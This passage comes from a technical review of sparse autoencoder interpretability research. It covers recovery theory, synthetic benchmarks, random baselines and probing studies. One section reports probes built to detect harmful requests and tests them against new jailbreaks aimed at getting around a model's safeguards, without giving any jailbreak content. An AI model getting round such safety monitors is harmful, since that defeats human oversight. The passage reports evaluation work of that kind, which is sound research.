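Hillar and Sommer (2015), in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, proved a result much like Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for atomic features. They assumed that every data point is an exact sum of at most $k$ out of $m$ sufficiently distinct directions, and that there are enough examples. Under those assumptions, any dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces all the data using at most $k$ at a time must be the true one, apart from the order and scale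 of its directions, no matter which algorithm found it.

A proof that the answer is unique does not provide a way to find it. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an algorithm that provably finds the true dictionary in a practical time. The algorithm requires features that are active at random, with at most about $\sqrt{n}$ active at once in $n$ dimensions. The number of features also cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which rules out superposition.

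An SAE trained on a language model does not meet Hillar and Sommer's conditions either, partly for reasons that also limit Peng and colleagues' theorem, such as imperfect reconstruction and nested features. Hillar and Sommer's proof requires several examples of every possible set of $k$ features. With 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ such sets.

The theorems also allow any method, however slow, for working out which features are active, whereas an SAE has to do it in one step. Suppose a model has a million features and 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs about 920 dimensions to identify the active features, while a single linear reading with a small permitted error needs about 20,000. An SAE's encoder is a linear reading followed by a cutoff, so it is closer to the second case. *Taming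 Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes existing SAE training algorithms as often lacking rigorous guarantees.

### Right directions, wrong strengths

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. They place the true features in arrangements that Elhage and colleagues had seen in small networks, such as opposite pairs and triangles. They argue that the true directions are then an optimal dictionary, but that the dictionary's latents often have the wrong activations.

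In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite features partly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the three latents have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature, which was the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all. In another example, three features spread evenly around a circle have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first latent fires, with an activation of 0.3.

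No encoder could recover the strengths in the first example, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 along opposite directions produce the same point as 0.2 and 0. Compression into two dimensions had already lost that information before the SAE received the data. If at most one feature is present at a time, nothing cancels, and Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE then recovers every strength exactly. In their experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the data became sparser.

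But their claim about the optimal dictionary is too broad to hold for the triangle. Their theorem allows spare latents, and four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would reconstruct every point in the plane without error, which the three true directions cannot do. Without pressure towards sparsity, the loss does not favour the true directions.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* includes that pressure. It examines how much of the remaining unexplained activation projects above the sparsity threshold along a given direction. Under the L1 loss from the first section, a single latent with direction $d$ lowers the loss on an input $x$ by $(d \cdot x - \lambda/2)^2$ if $d \cdot x > \lambda/2$, and by nothing otherwise.

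Suppose that two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone in a share $p$ of inputs and together in a share $q$. With λ = 1, a latent along one feature lowers the average loss by $0.25(p+q)$. A latent along the diagonal between them lowers it by $0.086p + 0.836q$, which is a larger reduction when $q$ is above $0.28p$. With λ = 0.2, the diagonal latent lowers the loss more when $q$ is above about $0.08p$. A single latent therefore represents one feature only if that feature mostly occurs without the other.

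According to the paper, merging and splitting come from the objective itself, while absorption and disagreement between runs arise because the latents chosen first change what remains for later ones. Gradient descent adjusts all latents together, so this sequential account may describe real training only loosely. The paper also proves that recovering a feature's direction is different from recovering its activations. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event.

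Theorists disagree about whether the loss itself causes absorption. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives conditions under which the true features achieve the lowest possible loss and absorption occurs only where training gets stuck. *C²R* (2026) proves, for two latents, that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. Both results can be correct if they cover different data. The proof of absorption showed that, for strictly nested features, the absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 loss, so any theorem that favours the true features has to exclude such data or use another loss. For TopK, absorption lowers the loss only if it frees a slot for another latent that improves reconstruction.

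### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues removed most of the complications described in earlier sections as causes of failure, including nested features, correlated features, and the wrong width or sparsity. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each one occur independently, with an average of 20 present at once and typical strengths around 1. They then gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

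When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

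The second result is less bad than it sounds, because feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences. The other three types' 7% to 9% would account for only 50% to 59%, so they still missed much of what an average input contains. Rare features also cannot explain why these three types failed when all features were equally frequent.

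Even TopK's 99.9% measures only how well it recovered directions. If 20 features of strength 1 are present, they shift the reading of any other feature by about 0.45 up or down. Of the 3,180 absent features, about 40 would have a reading above 1. An encoder that used the true directions and kept the 20 largest readings would pick only about seven of the 20 features that were present. Because the directions are spread almost evenly, changing the encoder's directions would help little. A researcher could steer with such a dictionary but could not rely on it to detect features.

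TopK's success also makes it hard to blame reconstruction and sparsity as such. TopK and BatchTopK both minimise squared error with an average of 20 active latents, and they differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. If they are right, the looser limit may allow a wrong dictionary to reach a lower loss. Alternatively, the true dictionary may also give BatchTopK its lowest loss, but training fails to find it. Starting a BatchTopK SAE from TopK's solution would distinguish the two. The objective would be at fault if training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the optimiser would be at fault if it didn't.

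### 16,384 features in families

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes the structure that the previous experiment left out. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees in which each feature has up to four children. A child can occur only with its parent, only one of a parent's children can be present at a time, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger. The most common features occur in 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%, and weak random correlations link features across families.

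The researchers trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They scored direction recovery by the average cosine similarity of paired latents and features, and activation recovery by F1, as in the first section. They also counted how many different features the latents matched, so that several latents matching the same feature counted only once.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both directions and activations, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well, scoring between Matryoshka and L1 autoencoders. L1 generally did badly, but when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary widely, it recovered directions better than any other type. They could not explain why.

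They also trained linear probes on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A single linear reading is therefore enough to detect a feature in these data, unlike in the 100-dimensional data, and the SAEs fell short because they had learned the wrong readings.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor recovery. Their encoder selects latents one at a time. It picks the latent with the largest reading, subtracts that latent's contribution from the input, and takes new readings from what is left. In the first section, a TopK encoder with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) chose the wrong pair for the input (3, 1). Matching Pursuit would first choose (1, 0) with an activation of 3, which leaves (0, 1). The readings would then be 0, 1 and 0.8, so it would choose (0, 1) next and reconstruct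 the input exactly.

With the right dictionary, Matching Pursuit is a better encoder. During training, though, it reduces the penalty for a wrong dictionary, because each new latent can correct the error left by the previous ones. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which made the features interfere more. Explained variance fell for the other SAE types but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its direction and activation scores got worse. They conclude that Matching Pursuit was fitting the interference between features instead of the features.

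This is stronger evidence against the objective than the failures in the 100-dimensional data, because here a method that achieved lower error found worse features. However, the benchmark's SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and hedging causes any SAE with too few latents to mix features. The researchers chose this width deliberately, because they expect SAEs for language models always to be too narrow, but the results therefore cannot show whether the objective or the lack of latents is to blame.

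### The same benchmark, the opposite ranking

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, including plain TopK, which the original SynthSAEBench evaluation did not include. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity of the closest matches between true and learned directions.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
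|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK did best on both measures. A BatchTopK SAE with TopK's latents would select slightly different ones on each input but should reconstruct almost as well. The trained BatchTopK SAE had much more error, which suggests that its training stopped at a poor solution. In these runs, better optimisation would probably have improved recovery as well as reconstruction, the opposite of what happened with Matching Pursuit.

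Matryoshka SAEs came last in this comparison but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The two teams measured recovery differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. They also trained the SAEs differently. The benchmark team adjusted the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data and designed a new auxiliary loss to revive silent Matryoshka latents. A recovery rate therefore describes one way of training an SAE type, and researchers should be cautious about using it to judge the type's objective.

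Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artifact of their simplified data, because on a real language model TopK SAEs did little better than versions with randomly fixed parts. But TopK's lead on the more realistic benchmark is evidence against that explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also mainly argue that the tests used on real models cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, those tests could not have revealed an advantage in recovery.

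### Near-perfect reconstruction and no features

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map when L1 autoencoders recover nested features and when they merge them. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature normally appeared in 1 of 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a chosen share of these pairs, one feature could occur only when the other did. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two, while merging required a latent that lay almost exactly along a mixture of two features.

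None of 200 runs across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width produced either outcome. Another 3,300 runs, using a faster and more common training method, covered all 165 planned combinations and also produced neither, although a third of them had too few latents for full recovery. In the 200 runs, reconstruction was almost perfect, but the similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, compared with roughly 0.35 for random directions. The share of latents that the SAEs used was also 10 to 28 times what it should have been. In SAEs with 256 latents, 75 to 123 were active on an average input, which contained four to eight features.

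Longer training is unlikely to help, since doubling it in the best setting raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the width to 512 made more difference, but even then SAEs matched only 3.6% of the features. The amount of nesting hardly mattered.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty was too weak for a one-step encoder. On the data without nesting, at the strongest setting (λ = 0.01), the true activations sum to about 12, which gives a penalty of 0.12. A dictionary spread evenly in all directions can reconstruct every input exactly with half of its latents active. Those activations sum to about 28, which gives a penalty of 0.28. Switching to the true features would lower the penalty by 0.16. But an encoder that read along the true directions would get the activation strengths wrong because of interference, and this would raise the reconstruction term by about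 1 even if exactly the right latents were active. The dense solution therefore has the lower total loss, and 48% of the SAE's latents were in fact active at that setting.

If this is right, the grid doesn't test whether a merged dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, because a dense dictionary has a lower loss than either. Plascencia also cautions that the proof that merging is optimal covers only two features and an ideal encoder, so the absence of merging does not show that training missed the best solution. The experiment also used only one random set of directions and one type of SAE.

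### A matching latent that never fires

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether latents whose directions match features also respond to those features. A small network compressed the 22 most important of 32 features into eight dimensions and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents, on the network's activations. Inputs contained fewer than two features on average. One SAE allowed four active latents per input, and the other, deliberately degraded, allowed 13. A feature counted as recovered if its best-matching decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature on its own and called the matching latent causally inert if it never fired.

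In the better SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, and two of the matching latents were inert. In the degraded SAE, 18 features counted as recovered, and three of the matching latents were inert. The paper's abstract gives the inert share as 77%, but this is 17 of all 22 matches in an earlier run, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as similar enough to count as recovered.

All five inert matches had the same cause. The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, as in the first example of Cui and colleagues, and the SAE had learned only one latent for each pair. In the better SAE, latent 78 fired whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 8 pointed the opposite way, so its reading was negative and ReLU set it to zero. The SAE therefore had no latent for feature 8, but the scoring ignored the minus sign, so feature 8 and latent 78 had a similarity of 0.9997.

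The match still had some meaning, because when Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose and the other outputs barely changed. The latent's direction could therefore control a feature that the latent could never detect. SynthSAEBench also ignores signs, but it pairs latents with features one to one, and almost none of its random directions are close to opposite.

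Each SAE came from a single training run. Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents was inert. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on data where features really are linear directions. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding correlations would only make their test harder. This reasoning holds only if the synthetic data are not harder than real activations in some other way.

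Interference may make them harder. If $K$ features with random directions are active in $n$ dimensions, they shift the reading of any other feature by about $\sqrt{K/n}$ times the typical strength of a feature. The amount of interference varies widely across the synthetic experiments. The first row of the table is Conjecture's 2022 experiment.

| True features | Dimensions | Active on average | Typical interference | Directions recovered |
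|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | Almost all |
| 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Partly, depending on SAE type and training |
| 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | Almost none |
| 3,200, equally common | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | Almost all by TopK, almost none by the other three types |

TopK succeeded where interference was highest, so interference alone doesn't decide the outcome. But it makes the two hardest tests poor guides to how often SAEs fail on language models. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so if the estimate of 200 to 250 active features is right, random directions would give it an interference of about 0.3. The real figure could be lower, because a trained network can arrange its features so that those that often occur together interfere less, while the experimenters placed theirs at random.

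SynthSAEBench has better support as a model of real SAEs because it reproduces several patterns from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal, and probes trained on labels beat them all. These patterns are similarities in ranking, so an F1 of 0.88 on the benchmark does not imply the same score on Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to model. Their data also leave out the curved features discussed earlier.

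The safest conclusion to carry over to language models is that an explained variance of 0.7, or even near-perfect reconstruction, does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true features. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and these experiments provide several. Synthetic data cannot show how often the same failure occurs in language models.

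## Random baselines and downstream tests on real models

The true features of language models are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect scores. A high score is evidence that an SAE has learned real features only if an SAE that hadn't learned them would score lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested several popular scores by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest.

### Autoencoders with random parts

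In their frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder columns keep their random starting directions and training adjusts only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder baseline, each latent's encoder direction is random and fixed, and training adjusts only its threshold and its decoder column. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder column can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to about 37 degrees.

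Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They measured explained variance and ran three other tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier used the single best latent to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing scores 0.5 on both of these tests. For causal editing, they used the RAVEL benchmark, copying latent activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and at preserving the others.

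The paper's abstract reports that the baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline did this well on all three. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
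|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract's probing score comes from the fully frozen decoder, and its editing score comes from the soft-frozen one, which also scored 0.88 for interpretability. The fully frozen decoder did much worse on editing and explained variance. The pattern was the same for JumpReLU, whose explained variance was 0.85 when fully trained, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.58 with a frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in the table from a distribution matched to the real activations, so even that decoder is not purely random. With evenly spread directions, its explained variance was only 0.43.

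Across both models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, too few to conclude that the SAEs were equally good in the remaining comparisons.

### What a soft-frozen column can learn

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the SAE's 73,728 random starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder succeeds by combining nearly random directions, not by finding features. But a column can carry much of a feature without coming that close to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any feature direction $f$, so training can turn the column to

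$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This column satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Editing with the column adds more of $r$ than of the feature, but $r$ overlaps very little with any other single feature. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore be a noisy copy of a learned one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The third column of this table gives the largest similarity that a decoder column can reach with a feature under each limit, if the two start at right angles.

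| Decoder | Largest turn | Largest similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, directions spread evenly | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | Any | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

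The first 18 degrees of freedom bring most of the improvement in editing, and the score then levels off. Learned directions therefore seem to improve editing about as much when the match is rough as when it is good.

Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so restricting the decoder hardly affects them. A frozen decoder prevents direction recovery but still allows activation recovery, which makes the frozen encoder the stricter baseline for these two scores. It did worse than the frozen decoder on both. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above guessing, which Korznikov and colleagues convincingly explain by noting that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will follow a concept by chance.

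An SAE that has learned nothing can also get an editing score close to a trained SAE's. On Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen JumpReLU decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5. Its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5 because it preserves everything the edit was not meant to change. All the editing scores on Llama and on the later Gemma layer were between 0.48 and 0.54, so the near-ties there mostly show that the test barely worked.

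Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports this narrower claim. An SAE can get much of its score on these tests without learning the right features, but training still improves most of the scores.

### Ordinary autoencoders on random transformers

Another way to test a score is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh random noise, so no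 word had a consistent representation.

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

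A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions $f_i$ with strengths $z_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i z_i f_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W f_i)$$

A linear map turns a sparse sum of directions into a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. Real transformers also have non-linear steps, but in toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a small random network could make the data easier for an SAE to describe sparsely. They do not know whether preserving the data's sparse structure or increasing its sparsity matters more in the Pythia models.

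Interpretability researchers replied that the scoring pipeline explains part of the result. A latent that fires only on the word "span" is the easiest kind to describe and check, so an SAE full of such latents can score well. Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that the latent fires on only one token. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The SAEs had learned different kinds of latents, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained transformer than from a random one.

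The result also does not show that SAEs invent features. The presence of a particular word is a real data factor, and a random network's activations carry it, so an SAE that learns a latent for "span" has found information that was in the activations. The score cannot show whether a latent reflects something the model learned or only structure in the text that almost any network would preserve.

The pipeline affects comparisons between SAEs too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four kinds of interpretability score on two models and found that pipeline choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described another problem, caused by the usual practice of averaging scores over latents. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B could have 65,536 latents, of which 2,304 are always active and do all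 the reconstruction, while the rest each fire on one particular pair of words. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.96, even though the latents that do the reconstruction are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

### Which benchmarks hold up

Chanin audited six of the tests in SAEBench. The audit checked whether each test gives the same score when repeated on the same SAE, whether the score improves as an SAE trains, and whether, on synthetic data, the test scores the SAEs that best recovered the true features highest.

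Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal both failed badly. Leask and colleagues had used the first to compare SAEs of different widths. The second starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, scores on both tests fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With the usual setting of 10 latents, scores on Spurious Correlation Removal still fell for two of four SAEs.

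On SynthSAEBench, Targeted Probe Perturbation at its usual setting had almost no rank correlation with direction recovery (−0.03). Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting but ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, its correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Sparse probing tracked direction recovery best, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE had the capacity to learn. But probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test can therefore rank SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one with poor directions.

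The standard version of sparse probing uses five datasets. With one latent, Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE was smaller, at 0.029, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs. A newer version with 113 datasets needs a difference of only 0.004, so it would test the frozen baselines much more precisely.

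Small design changes were hard to detect even with the better tests. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and could confidently distinguish them on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were 113-dataset probing with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. On several of the remaining measures, a different version scored best with each seed. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the interpretability score against true features, because synthetic activations come with no text or language model.

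### Do the latents make better classifiers?

Another way to test SAEs is to see whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with the 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They expected SAE latents to help most when data were scarce or unreliable. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

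Their tasks included deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player and whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly. To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the final results, they simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They measured whether this researcher got better results on new data when SAE probes were among the options.

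With plenty of data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. Validation data don't reliably show which probe is best when labels are wrong or the kind of text changes, so for those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

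A single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The SAE may have split a general concept by language, or the model may have a separate feature for the English phrase. Either way, the latent would be a poor detector of living rooms, but it would be a poor guide to the model only if the SAE had split the concept.

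*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that, throughout the project, apparent successes of SAEs shrank or disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the standard methods a good way to combine tokens too. The researchers also used one latent to find many sentences wrongly labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset, but ordinary logistic regression found the same errors.

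### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues trained probes on a task closer to AI safety, detecting whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. They tested the probes on different requests with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The test also included requests that looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

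An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of request. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Additional SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had left out information relevant to harmful intent. On familiar requests, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well as one trained on the original activations, but on the new requests its AUC was 0.048 lower. This is direct evidence that the dictionary was incomplete, but not that its latents were unnatural.

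The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these findings and other researchers' negative results. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from finding a model's true concepts, and they were unsure whether such concepts exist, but they did not call SAEs useless.

### Why a poor classifier can have natural latents

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. The SAE may have lacked some of the relevant features or learned them imperfectly. It may also have learned accidental patterns in the data as accurately as the relevant ones, so the probe would be no more likely to use the right latents than the wrong ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail.

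That last effect can be large. Suppose a harmfulness score is the sum of 200 features that point at right angles to each other and vary independently by the same amount. A linear probe can read the score perfectly, because the 200 directions add up to one direction that captures the total. A perfect SAE has a separate latent for each feature, so a probe limited to 20 latents captures only 10% of the variation in the score, a correlation of 0.32. The SAE would do much worse than the linear probe even though every latent was correct.

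Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, made a similar argument in response to the DeepMind results. Marks expected that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed the activations might not produce probes that generalise much better. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs specifically. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still counts against SAEs, because it means they failed to find the right concept. The researcher said this was either because harmful intent is not a true concept or because the SAEs are bad. That is a fair objection to using SAEs for this task, but it leaves open whether the latents are natural.

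Human labels can also make an SAE look worse than it is. Another commenter imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", which almost always agrees with the human definition of harmful. A probe trained on human labels would learn the human definition. An SAE that found the model's concept would be slightly less accurate on those labels, even though that concept is the one that would help a researcher understand the model. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request, instead of whether they match human labels.

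### Finding concepts nobody had specified

All the tests so far start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom later proposed the theory of atomic features, argue that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage. An SAE's latents cannot contain more information than the activations they come from, and researchers can train a probe on labels to find the concept's direction in those activations. But a probe doesn't help researchers who don't know which concept to look for, while an SAE gives them a long list of candidates.

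Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what kind of headline attracts more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Smith and colleagues made a similar discovery on a smaller scale. They learned from one of their best latents, which was for question marks, that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions.

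Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that this use tolerates unreliable latents. Once researchers have used an SAE to find a concept, they can label the data for it directly and no longer need the latent. A latent with gaps would be a bad detector but could still lead them to a good hypothesis. For the same reason, success at discovery is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered natural features, because a latent that had absorbed or combined several features could also lead to a correct hypothesis.

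Another of their examples bears more directly on what a model represents. Anthropic researchers used a close relative of the SAE to study a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second. When the researchers intervened on the model's internal activity, the results supported this explanation. That experiment is stronger evidence that the "rabbit" latent matches something the model uses than a high interpretability or probing score could be.

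## Changing the objective: does the problem go away?

Researchers tested the "rabbit" latent by intervening on a model, and they can similarly test the training loss by changing it. If the loss causes absorption and combination latents, adding a term that penalizes them should make them less common. Reconstruction should also get worse, because the penalty steers training away from dictionaries that helped fit the activations. If it gets only slightly worse, the dictionaries learned with and without the penalty score almost equally on the ordinary loss, and a weak penalty was enough to change which one training reached.

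### Nested dictionaries

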